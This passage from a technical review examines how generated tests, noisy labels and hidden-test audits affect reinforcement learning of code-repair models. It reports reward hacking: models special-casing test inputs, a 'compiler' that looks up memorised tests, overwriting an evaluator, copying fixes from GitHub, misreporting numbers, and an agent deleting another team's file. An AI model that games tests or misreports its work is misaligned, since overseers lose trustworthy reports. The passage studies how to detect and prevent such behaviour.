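Trusted labels on randomly chosen problems barely helped here, because the wrong majority labels on the other problems still caused collapse. Even perfect knowledge of the gaps didn't help the smallest model. CARE scored higher even though it had to guess the gaps, so dropping doubtful majority labels or giving them less weight must account for much of its advantage.

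For a designer who already has trusted tests for a fixed fifth of the tasks, the more relevant comparison is between training on those tasks alone and adding the rest with majority labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues found that the model did better when trained only on the randomly chosen trusted tasks, so adding tasks with unfiltered labels can be worse than leaving them out.

A designer can also run trusted checks on only some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried a perfect checker on either every tenth step or every second step. Using it on every second step halves how often a trigger is rewarded, which probably explains why only that schedule prevented the "python" collapse. The trusted steps would have to cover the same kinds of task as the others. If only contest problems had trusted tests, a fixer could learn good habits on those problems and keep bad habits on other tasks.

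### Giving a weak checker extra votes

Checking answers with a program can improve a majority vote, even if the check is often wrong. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a small verifier model translated the reasoning behind each answer into Python code. If running the code gave the same final answer, that answer counted as verified and received several votes, typically five, instead of one. The answer with the most votes became the label.

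The verifier's precision was 25 to 39%, so most of the answers it approved were wrong. It can still help if it approves a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose 14 of 64 answers are correct, 18 share one mistake and the rest are scattered. The verifier approves seven of the correct answers, four of the 18 and eight of the others, for a precision of 37%. If each approved answer counts as five votes and every other answer as one, the correct answer beats the shared mistake 42 to 34, although it would have lost an unweighted vote 14 to 18.

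Counting only approved answers is riskier than a weighted vote, because a few verifier mistakes can decide the result. Suppose the correct answer leads by ten votes to three, but the verifier approves one of the ten and two of the three. If each approved answer counts as five votes and the rest count as one, the correct answer still wins by 14 to 11. Counting only approved answers would pick the wrong answer by two votes to one.

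Liao and colleagues saw the same pattern in training. Training with weighted votes produced higher scores than training with plain majority votes in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics benchmarks, and raised the models' average scores by 1.5 to 2.9 points. The largest single gain was from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024. Giving approved answers extra votes helped at every finite weight above one that they tried, while hard filtering, which ignores unapproved answers, did worse. A verifier with very weak coding ability could make the labels less stable than a plain vote.

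A more precise checker can safely be used to reject answers on its own. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that accepted a majority answer only if software could formally prove it. This check had a precision of 84.5%, and one model's average score was 35.40, compared with 35.56 with trusted labels.

ExecCritic's rule gives a generated test a veto of this kind over the large rewards, so the test's errors matter more than if it were one vote among several. However, Liao and colleagues' results may not carry over to long training runs. They trained small models (1 to 4 billion parameters) directly on the benchmark questions, the setting in which He and colleagues found majority votes relatively safe.

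### Replacing suspect labels during training

In online label refinement, Yang and colleagues start with a label for every problem and assume that many are wrong. They had observed early improvement on mislabelled problems, so an answer that keeps gaining support as the model improves is a good candidate for the true one.

Each time training returns to a problem, the method records the most common answer and its share of the group. After about five passes through the data, it replaces the stored label if

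- the share has been rising, with a fitted slope above a threshold (0.05 worked best in most settings), and
- the current majority answer is also the one that has most often been the majority so far.

If the majority answer received 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 of eight votes over five passes, the slope of its vote share would be 0.0875 per pass. The method would then replace the label if the majority answer had usually been the same.

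The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 24.8% before training. The wrong labels were active, meaning the model itself had produced them.

| Share of wrong labels | Ordinary GRPO | With label refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

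Majority votes alone, with no stored labels, reached 36.9%. When half the labels were wrong, using them unchanged was therefore slightly worse than using none, but refining them was clearly better. At that error rate, more than 90% of the majority answers the method selected were correct, and dropping either condition cut that accuracy by about 20 points. With 90% of the labels wrong, the method only brought the model back to roughly where it had started.

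Yang and colleagues' theory helps to explain the limit. Correct answers gain ground on mislabelled problems if the share of wrong labels is below

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n),

where G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how much learning on the former helps with the latter. If the advantages are equal and γ is 1, the limit is one half. If γ is 0.5, it falls to a third.

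The proof also assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label. This assumption is likely to fail when the test writer repeats the fixer's mistake. In the lantern group, where five of eight programs returned 1.0, an expected output of 1.0 would probably satisfy both conditions.

### Matching the design to the trusted data

The designs differ in how much trusted data they need and which errors they can tolerate. Only ExecCritic, CURE and FixAudit involved programs. The other results come from arithmetic or mathematics, where comparing two answers is much easier than comparing two programs.

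| Design | Trusted data needed | Errors it can tolerate | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated test as a hint (Tang and colleagues) | Hidden tests for every task | Wrong expected outputs of any kind, if the fixer learns to ignore them | Weak hidden tests |
| Generated test as a gate (Tao and colleagues) | Official tests for every task | Wrong programs that pass the generated test | Wrong tests that reject correct programs |
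| Trusted checker on some steps (Egashira and colleagues) | Trusted checks on 10 to 50% of steps | Habits that the other checker rewards | Too few trusted steps |
| CARE (Wang, Lu and colleagues) | Labels for 20% of problems, chosen during training | Wrong majority labels that a classifier can spot | A fixed or random choice of problems |
| CURE's tests as the reward (Wang, Yang and colleagues) | Tests for about 4,500 problems, to train the test writer | Unrelated errors among several tests | The same misreading in every test |
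| Label refinement (Yang and colleagues) | No separate trusted set, but enough correct labels | About half the labels wrong | Wrong labels that the model already prefers |
| Weighted votes (Liao and colleagues) | None, but a tool that can run checks | Verifier precision of 25 to 39% | A verifier with very weak coding ability |
| Majority votes (He and colleagues) | None | Wrong majorities, on small datasets | Long training on large datasets |

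The hint design is the natural choice when trusted tests cover every task. If they cover only some tasks, a sensible baseline is to train on those alone, with generated tests as hints. The designer can then add tasks with generated labels, starting with those where several independently written tests or programs agree, and keep them only if results improve on held-out trusted tests. Tasks with doubtful labels can wait until someone checks the labels.

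## Checking that the hidden tests deserve trust

When generated tests serve only as hints, the fixer learns what counts as correct from the hidden tests alone, so any mistakes in them affect its training. A hidden test with a wrong expected output can reject correct programs. Hidden tests can also miss cases and accept wrong programs, and sometimes a fixer can guess their contents or access them directly.

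### Wrong expected outputs in hidden tests

Hidden tests often get their expected outputs from a reference solution, which may have a bug. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes an example from MBPP+, which adds about a hundred generated tests to each of several hundred MBPP problems. The task is to find the length of the longest run of uppercase letters in a text. The reference solution overwrites its running maximum instead of keeping the larger value, so it returns 0 for "Aaa" when the right answer is 1. As a result, 48 of the problem's 102 extra tests have wrong expected outputs, and no correct program can pass them all.

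An error like this also makes correct hints look wrong. An audit against the faulty reference counts a generated test that correctly expects 1 for "Aaa" as invalid, and a fixer that follows the test may lose reward. Under FixAudit's rule against regressions, a correct repair earns 0 if it fails a hidden test that the flawed program passed because both contained the same error.

In other cases the stored output is only one of several right answers. According to *CodeContests+* (2025), about a quarter of Codeforces problems accept more than one output. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) used CodeContests' own tests to check the solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and on 35 of 122 problems some of them failed. The paper points to problems with several valid answers and to generated inputs that break the problem's rules.

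In large codebases, a hidden test may check something that the bug report never mentions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real bug reports used to train coding agents. They counted a task as flawed only if its tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the report, and found that 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) were flawed. Language models decided whether each alternative was reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect test conditions and agreed that, for 33 of them, neither the report nor the code specified the detail the test required.

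One flawed task requires a warning when a function receives literal JSON text but doesn't specify the wording. The hidden test passes only if the warning matches the project's exact sentence. All eight repairs in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only this test. GRPO gives each passing repair an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so it rewards a lucky or memorised choice of words.

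The common precaution of dropping tasks that a model never solves mostly removes flawed tasks that have little effect on training. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of the never-solved tasks were flawed, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. GRPO learns only from groups whose rewards differ, and the flawed tasks that the model never solved supplied 0.9% of those groups, compared with 19.5% from the flawed tasks it sometimes solved.

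Zhang, Xu and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on different sets of 512 tasks. The table shows the average share of benchmark tasks the model solved over three training runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
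| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong repairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audited tasks produced scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than the original tasks did. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when the researchers averaged the two, every audited run gained more than every original run. Replacing the never-solved tasks gave no such improvement.

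### Missing cases

Suppose a wrong program passes each hidden test with probability 0.8, and the tests are independent. Its chance of passing 3 out of 3 tests is 0.8³, or about 51%, but its chance of passing 20 out of 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so 20 tests would catch almost every wrong program.

Real tests are not independent, partly because the same person or program usually writes all the tests for a problem. If an input generator always puts a lantern close to the start of the street, the flawed lantern program will pass the twentieth test as easily as the first. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, estimate that n tests with an average correlation of ρ are worth about

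n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tests. With ρ = 0.2, 20 tests are worth about 4.2, and the wrong program passes all of them about 39% of the time. Adding more tests of the same kind can never make them worth more than 1/ρ, which is 5 here, so the chance stays above about 33%. Ma and colleagues saw detection level off in this way when they ran randomly generated inputs on contest problems.

Wrong programs also differ in how hard they are to catch. Suppose half of them pass each test with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.61. The average is still 0.8, but about 41% of the wrong programs now pass all 20 tests. Training reinforces these programs, nearly all of which have the subtler bugs.

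Existing test suites miss many errors. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's private tests and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode, which rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports that the original CodeContests tests reject only about 76 to 78% of known-wrong programs. The number of tests is also a poor measure of a suite's quality. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found only a weak relationship between the size of a model-written suite and the share of real bugs it detects.

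For real software projects, the November 2026 version of Rajan's audit found that known-incorrect patches passed the tests on 11 of 49 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%). The share rose to 57.8% when a stronger model wrote the patches. Gupta and Joshi report 28.5%, but that figure comes from the audit's first version and is out of date, because three of the 14 tasks it counted had passed only with the correct fix.

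A model wrote those patches while trying to pass the tests without solving the task, so the figures show how far the tests can be exploited, not how often ordinary repairs exploit them. Rajan also checked 873 patches from a published training set, all of which had passed their tests. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes.

### What weak tests do to training

Zhang measured the effect of missing test cases in a preregistered experiment, with the main analysis fixed before the results were known. Each run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. Five runs used MBPP's original tests for the reward, about three per problem, and the other five used the much larger set of extra tests in MBPP+. Zhang then scored all the trained models on the extra tests for 292 other problems.

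Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On the held-out problems, however, models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. This meets the standard Zhang set in advance, which counted a loss of less than 1.5 points as harmless. But training raised held-out scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss near the top of the interval would still be a sizeable part of the gain.

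A good deal of bad code earned reward, which the fixed scores don't show. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that just under half were actually wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, ambiguous requirements and time limits.

The model kept receiving reward for wrong programs but didn't learn to write more of them. One reason is that GRPO gives every passing program in a group the same advantage. If a group of eight contains three correct programs that pass, two wrong ones that pass and three that fail, all five passing programs get an advantage of +0.77. The update favors the two wrong programs over the failing ones, but not over the correct ones. Wrong programs received all of the positive advantage only when no correct program in the group passed, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with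 at least one pass.

The errors also had little in common that the model could learn to repeat. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and training mostly selected among them. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that predictable errors do the most damage when a model can exploit them on many tasks. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and found that exploitation did not grow, although the test was too weak to rule out growth for one of them.

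Larger models, longer tasks or a more exploitable checker could give a different result. Gupta and Joshi list one model that answered with the words "Thought Process:" 94% of the time because a judge model accepted them, and another that learned to overwrite its evaluator and ended up solving only 1.2% of its problems.

The SWE-Gym experiment gave a result much like Zhang's. The extra tests in the last row of the earlier table covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong repairs that had been passing. They lowered the training reward on those tasks by about 13 points. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues applied the new tests to repairs from the runs without them, the reward fell by about as much, so the model had hardly changed its behaviour. The benchmark scores didn't change detectably, but some wrong repairs pass the benchmarks' own tests, so these scores can't show whether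 the model wrote fewer of them.

Weak tests can also leave a model with too little to learn from. *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on 10,000 random tasks from the synthetic KodCode collection. The reward quickly approached 1, so the model learned little from most groups of sampled solutions, and its average score on three benchmarks fell from 57.2 to 56.7.

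Removing tasks that were too easy or had too few tests brought the average to 57.7. Using tests from Themis on the filtered data raised it to 58.8. Themis has a language model write one program that generates inputs and another that checks them against the problem's rules, then runs a reference solution to get the expected outputs. The 1.1-point gain is the better evidence for the value of stronger tests, because the random KodCode tasks were easy as well as poorly tested, and either problem could have pushed the reward towards 1.

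### Hidden tests that the fixer can infer or reach

A hint can reveal a hidden test if both use the same input. If the hint's expected output is right, a repair can then earn a reward by hard-coding that output for that input, without fixing the bug. The reward is small under FixAudit's formula, but it still becomes a large advantage if no other repair in the group gains anything.

Regular patterns in the tests are another risk. Rajan found a wrong fix in published training data that recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table.

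A fixer that can run commands and use the internet has more direct ways to pass hidden tests without solving the task itself. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. The benchmark had also run its tests in the same workspace the agent used, so changes outside the submitted patch could affect the result. The researchers cut off all network access except to the model itself, removed the project history that contained the fix, and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the project.

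A fixer that only writes a program has fewer opportunities to access the tests, but its program still runs on a machine that may hold them. It is safest to give the program one input at a time and compare its output in a separate process, so the program never has access to the expected outputs.

### Auditing the tests before training

Checking hidden tests starts with the expected outputs. For contest problems, a designer can run several accepted solutions by different authors on every hidden input. If the outputs differ, the input may break the problem's rules, the problem may have several right answers, or one solution may be wrong. Problems with several right answers need a checker, a small program that decides whether an output is acceptable. *CodeContests-O* (2026) found that checkers let more correct programs pass, but also slightly more wrong ones.

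Agreement between solutions is good evidence but not proof, because the solutions can rest on the same misunderstanding. A test that every sampled program fails is also worth checking, though it may be correct. Zhang found cases where all five training runs had adopted the same wrong convention.

Most software projects have only one known fix, so someone has to write an alternative. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer implement each revised task from its instructions alone, and kept the revision only if the second engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Their full review took 23 engineers 404 hours and led them to repair or remove 480 of 731 tasks. As a first pass, having a language model compare the tests with the bug report takes less work. In the SWE-Gym audit, one such comparison matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks for Claude and 95% for GPT.

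Finding the cases that the hidden tests miss requires wrong programs. These can come from rejected contest submissions, but the fixer's own failed repairs matter most because the reward must be accurate on programs like them. If the tests reject all 30 known-wrong programs in a sample, up to about 10% of similar wrong programs could still pass, at 95% confidence. Even in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Rajan found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

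Zhang's version of this check takes little compute. It samples 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail the larger suite. The results predicted which problems would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half of these errors.

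Every new test also has to be run on the known-correct programs. On one task in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), added tests cut false positives from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct programs that passed fell from 100% to 80.52%. If the first two figures are false-positive rates, J fell from 0.80 to 0.78, so the stricter suite was no better by that measure. It may still be preferable if false positives do more harm than false negatives.

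The next step is to compare every hint's input with the hidden inputs and discard any hint that matches. The comparison should ignore differences that don't affect the answer, such as the order of the lanterns. Discarding the hint is better than discarding the hidden test, because losing hidden tests would weaken the reward. Since the test writer keeps producing new hints, this check has to run throughout training.

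### A second hidden set

Even a careful audit covers only the programs that exist at the time. A second hidden test set that never enters the reward can show whether the fixer later learns to exploit the first. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used two suites in this way for 30 large programming tasks. Coding agents could see the suite that tests features separately, but not the one that combines them. The hidden suite adds no new requirements, so a program that fully meets the specification should pass both. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs.

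These agents could see the tests they were working towards, whereas a fixer in training gets only a reward from the first hidden set. The same comparison still works: at regular intervals, the designer scores the current fixer's repairs on both sets and records the difference. The warning sign is a difference that grows during training, since a constant one may only mean that one set is harder.

The second set should come from a different test generator and, where possible, a different reference solution. Otherwise both sets may miss the same cases or contain the same wrong outputs, and the gap will stay small while the fixer learns the error. The second set should also include problems that the fixer never trains on, because the extra reward in Zhang's experiment came from the training problems and was not detectable on other problems. If the designer uses the second set to choose which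 version of the fixer to keep, the final evaluation needs another set, since repeated selection favours versions that happen to do well on the tests used to choose them.

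## Finding out whether the fixer follows, ignores or exploits hints

A high score on hidden tests doesn't show how a fixer uses its hints, since a fixer that copies every expected output can also score well. Finding out requires changing the hints while keeping the programs the same.

### Four behaviours

Suppose a fixer receives the flawed lantern program and a hint with lanterns at 8 and 9 on a street of length 10. It can respond in four ways:

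- Obeying: it makes the program return whatever the hint expects, whether that is the true 8.0 or the wrong 4.0.
- Ignoring: it makes the same repair that it would have made without a hint.
- Selective use: it works out the answer from the problem description, uses a right hint to find the bug and rejects a wrong output. (It may still learn something from a wrong hint's input.)
- Exploiting: it uses the hint as a shortcut. It might add a special case that returns 8.0 for this exact street and leaves the bug in place everywhere else. It might also take the mere presence of a hint as proof of a bug, and edit a correct program without checking whether the hint makes sense.

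The same fixer can follow, ignore and exploit hints. For example, it might check hints on easy problems and obey them on hard ones, so it makes more sense to measure how often each behaviour occurs than to give the fixer a single label.

### The same programs under four conditions

The test needs a set of programs with trusted tests, some faulty and some correct. The current fixer's own first attempts are the best source. The fixer receives each program four times, in separate conversations:

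- With a valid hint. For a faulty program, this should be a test that reveals the bug. For a correct program, it is a test that the program passes.
- With a wrong hint. This has the same input as the valid hint but a wrong expected output, preferably one that the test writer really produced.
- With an unrelated hint, which is a test from another problem in the same format.
- With no hint.

The trusted tests then show how many faulty programs the fixer repaired and how many programs it damaged, either by breaking a correct one or by causing a regression in a faulty one. Comparing the code before and after shows how many programs it left unchanged.

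Running each returned program on the hint's input and on a few close variants can also reveal special cases. Doubling every length in the lantern test gives a street of length 20 with lanterns at 16 and 18, and the right answer doubles to 16.0. If a program returns 8.0 for the original street but 2.0 for the doubled one, it almost certainly contains a special case for the original street.

| Behaviour | Sign |
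|---|---|
| Obeying wrong hints | The program returns the wrong expected output, and wrong hints cause more damage than no hint |
| Ignoring all hints | Repairs, damage and unchanged programs are about the same in all four conditions |
| Using hints selectively | Valid hints increase repairs, while results with wrong hints stay close to those with no hint |
| Special-casing the input | The program matches the hint on its exact input but fails on close variants |
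| Treating any hint as proof of a bug | The fixer leaves fewer correct programs unchanged with an unrelated hint than with no hint |

The prompt shouldn't describe the program as faulty, since that would hide the last behaviour. The fixer also needs the same number of attempts in every condition. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the hint with the effect of a second attempt.

Some of the wrong hints should repeat the program's mistake, such as an expected output of 1.0 for the flawed lantern program. The flawed program will pass these tests, so they can show whether a pass stops the fixer from looking for the bug.

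Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the fixer damages 15% of correct programs in one condition and 20% in another. With 500 correct programs in each condition and independent results, the 95% margin of error on that difference is almost five points either way. Comparing results program by program usually narrows the margin.

### How an average score can hide obedience

Suppose two fixers, A and B, each receive 100 faulty and 100 correct programs in all four conditions. All numbers in this table are invented.

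| Fixer and hint | Faulty programs repaired | Correct programs broken | Correct programs unchanged | Correct programs at the end (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no hint | 40 | 10 | 60 | 130 |
| A, valid | 76 | 5 | 80 | 171 |
| A, wrong | 20 | 50 | 15 | 70 |
| A, unrelated | 38 | 14 | 45 | 124 |
| B, no hint | 40 | 10 | 60 | 130 |
| B, valid | 58 | 5 | 80 | 153 |
| B, wrong | 38 | 14 | 52 | 124 |
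| B, unrelated | 40 | 10 | 58 | 130 |

If three-quarters of the hints are valid and the rest are wrong, the fixers get identical scores:

- A: 0.75 × 171 + 0.25 × 70 = 145.75
- B: 0.75 × 153 + 0.25 × 124 = 145.75

A and B both finish with about 73% of the programs correct, so neither the average reward nor a benchmark score would distinguish them. But when the hint is wrong, A breaks half of the correct programs, while B breaks 14 of 100. A also edits more correct programs than B does when the hint is unrelated to the problem.

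Write V, W and N for the number of correct programs at the end with valid, wrong and no hints. Hints improve the overall result only if the share of valid hints is above

(N − W) / (V − W).

This break-even share is 60/101, or about 59%, for A and 6/29, or about 21%, for B. If half of the hints were valid, A would finish with 120.5 correct programs, fewer than the 130 it gets with no hints, and B would finish with 138.5.

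The calculation assumes that valid and wrong hints are equally common for faulty and correct programs. But a hint that contradicts a correct program is always wrong, so a designer should weight the results by how often each combination occurs.

### Irrelevant feedback

Gehring and colleagues ran part of this test on the Llama models they had trained to use test results. When a program failed a public test, they replaced the real feedback with results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. They ran 20 conversations for each of 282 problems.

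The trained models repaired far fewer programs with the unrelated feedback. The share of problems solved in a single conversation fell, and the gap widened as the models got more attempts, but the chance that at least one of ten conversations solved the problem fell only slightly. Gehring and colleagues conclude that without useful feedback, the models fall back on writing a series of different programs, some of which happen to be right.

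So these models don't ignore their feedback. However, test results from another problem are easy to recognise as irrelevant, and the experiment doesn't show what the models would do with a plausible wrong output for the right problem. Even with unrelated feedback, a request for another attempt was reliable evidence of a bug, because a conversation continued only if the program had failed.

### Tests from better and worse writers

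ExecCritic provides better evidence about wrong hints. Tao and colleagues gave tests from several sources to the same two fixers, one untrained and one trained. They measured each test writer by how often its test failed on the buggy code and passed on the project's own fix. The last two columns give the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each fixer solved.

| Source of the tests | Tests that fail on the bug and pass on the fix | Untrained fixer | Trained fixer |
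|---|---|---|---|
| No test, first attempt only | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen test writer | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen test writer | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained writer lowered the untrained fixer's score by 3.9 points and the trained fixer's by 3.7. ExecCritic submits a first attempt immediately if it passes the test, so a poor test can lower the score only when the fixer turns a correct program into a wrong one. Assuming first attempts were equally good with and without tests, each fixer broke correct solutions on nearly 20 of the 500 tasks, and on more if it also repaired some wrong ones.

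Both fixers could have ignored a bad test, since the system lets them submit a program that still fails. But the trained fixer saw only trusted tests in training, where a failure always meant the program was wrong, so it had no reason to learn to ignore a test.

The raw figures may slightly understate how well the trained fixer resisted, because it had more correct first attempts to lose. Its net loss was 5.4% of its correct first attempts, compared with 6.4% for the untrained fixer. The difference is small, and the two fixers started from different programs.

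A straight line between the results for the two Qwen test writers puts the break-even point at roughly 45% good tests for the untrained fixer and 41% for the trained one. These percentages are shares of all tasks, including those where the writer produced no usable test and the fixer kept its first attempt. Among the tests a fixer saw, the break-even share must be at least as high. The test writers also differ in ways other than accuracy, such as how much of the required behaviour their tests cover.

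The experiment has no condition in which the fixer revises its program without a test, and its results combine right and wrong tests. So it can't show whether the fixer followed wrong expected outputs or made careless edits after being told that something had failed.

### Treating a request as proof of a bug

A fixer trained only on faulty programs can learn to assume that every program has a bug, even without hints. Zhan and colleagues' models did this, as regular checks on 200 correct programs showed during training. With a reward based only on unit tests, the share of these programs that the 4-billion-parameter model left alone fell from 30.8% at the start to an average of 20.5% over the last three checks. A fixer that always receives hints about real bugs could similarly learn to assume that every hint is right.

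The effect also appeared in larger codebases. Zhan and colleagues applied the correct fix to SWE-bench Verified projects, then asked a 27-billion-parameter model to solve the issue. The untrained model broke 11.0% of these projects, and training on unit tests alone raised that to 13.1%. When training also included the extra reward for precise edits, the model broke 8.9%.

The model's edits are a more reliable guide to how it uses hints than its written reasoning. Zhan and colleagues counted how often a 9-billion-parameter model cited the prompt as evidence that a bug must exist. Unit-test training raised this rate from 0.25 to 0.59 times per 1,000 words on faulty programs but lowered it from 1.10 to 0.49 on correct ones, even though the trained model left fewer correct programs unchanged.

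Unchanged programs also need checking. The 9-billion-parameter model with the precise-edit reward left about half of the correct programs unchanged, but its reasoning reached the 16,384-token limit on 99% of all the correct programs. On the few where it stopped earlier, it left only 14% unchanged. It seems to return the original code mainly when it reaches the limit before settling on a bug. The thinking limit should therefore be the same in all four conditions, and the results should include how often the fixer reaches it.

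### Success that disappears without the hint

A fixer may use valid hints well and still become worse at repairing programs without them. The no-hint condition measures this directly. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a related measure for mathematics problems, called hint reliance. For a correct answer y to a problem q with a hint h, it is

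log π(y | q, h) − log π(y | q),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. A value near zero means that the model was about as likely to write the answer without the hint. A large value means that the answer depended on it.

The average reliance, ρ, limits how much of the success can disappear. Let p_h be the chance of success with the hint and p the chance without it. Among correct answers only, y has probability π(y | q, h)/p_h with the hint and π(y | q)/p without it. Substituting these into the definition and averaging gives

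ρ = log(p_h / p) + D,

where D measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct answers. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so

p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ).

If a model solves 60% of problems with hints and ρ is log 3, or about 1.1, it must solve at least 20% without them. If ρ is log 100, the lower bound is only 0.6%. The actual rate without hints could be much higher, because a hint can also change which correct answer the model writes.

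Xia and colleagues distinguish a hint that suggests factoring an expression, which the model could have thought of by itself, from one that gives the factors and so does the important step for it. In their system, a hint writer helped only with problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. The model's reliance on hints rose steadily during training unless the hint writer was penalized for it.

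They tested the resulting models without hints. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Hints, no penalty for reliance | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| Hints, with a penalty for reliance | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Hints during training improved the models' performance without hints, even when the penalty wasn't applied, so some reliance isn't necessarily harmful. In program repair, high reliance on valid hints may be desirable if the fixer will always have a test. Reliance becomes a problem when hints are missing or wrong.

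Reliance also doesn't show whether the fixer checked the hint, and it covers only correct answers, so it misses a special-cased program that fails the hidden tests. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the answer's length, which makes long and short answers easier to compare, but the bound no longer applies. For a fixer, counting repairs with and without hints is simpler.

### Waiting for feedback

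A fixer that will get test results after its first attempt has less incentive to get that attempt right. Tao and colleagues tested whether ExecCritic's first-attempt bonus counters this by training a fixer without the bonus.

| Training | Solved on the first attempt | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repair training | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| With test feedback, no bonus | 66.4% | 71.4% |
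| With test feedback and the bonus | 68.3% | 72.6% |

Removing the bonus lowered first-attempt scores by 1.9 points. Tao and colleagues suggest that the bonus discourages the fixer from waiting for feedback before giving a complete solution. The difference is nine or ten tasks, and some of it could come from variation between training runs, so it is only weak evidence that the fixer waits when there is no bonus.

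First attempts can also get worse for reasons other than the model waiting for feedback. Gehring and colleagues scored their 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three independent attempts without feedback. On the test problems, it solved 11.6% before training and 9.5% after training with feedback. Waiting for feedback probably didn't cause this drop, because a model trained without any feedback also fell, to 9.9%. On the validation problems, the feedback-trained model improved from 9.4% to 16.2%.

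### Special cases and other exploits

Special-casing a hint's input should rarely increase the reward in a hint-based design, but the fixer may still do it because of earlier training in which visible tests decided the reward.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this habit by changing the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. A program that follows the specification must fail, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. The wrong-hint condition works similarly. However, a pass doesn't show whether the model deliberately cheated or trusted the test more than the specification. Running the program on close variants of the input helps show whether it special-cases that input or follows the wrong test more generally.

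*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents LiveCodeBench problems in a setting where they could easily hard-code test cases or edit the test files. It used held-out tests, a language model judge and a check for edited test files to detect cheating. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. Honest mistakes also fail held-out tests, so a failure alone doesn't show whether the agent cheated.

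A judge should read the code, not the fixer's account of it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examined runs that a grader had marked as cheating. Many seemed to be grading errors, but closer inspection showed that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had misreported numbers in its own solutions.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. In its November 2026 reports, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

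These figures cover more than test exploitation. Faisal describes one agent that was supposed to free space in a shared cache and deleted a large file another team was using. A model's score on such a benchmark is therefore only a rough guide to how it would treat hints in program repair.

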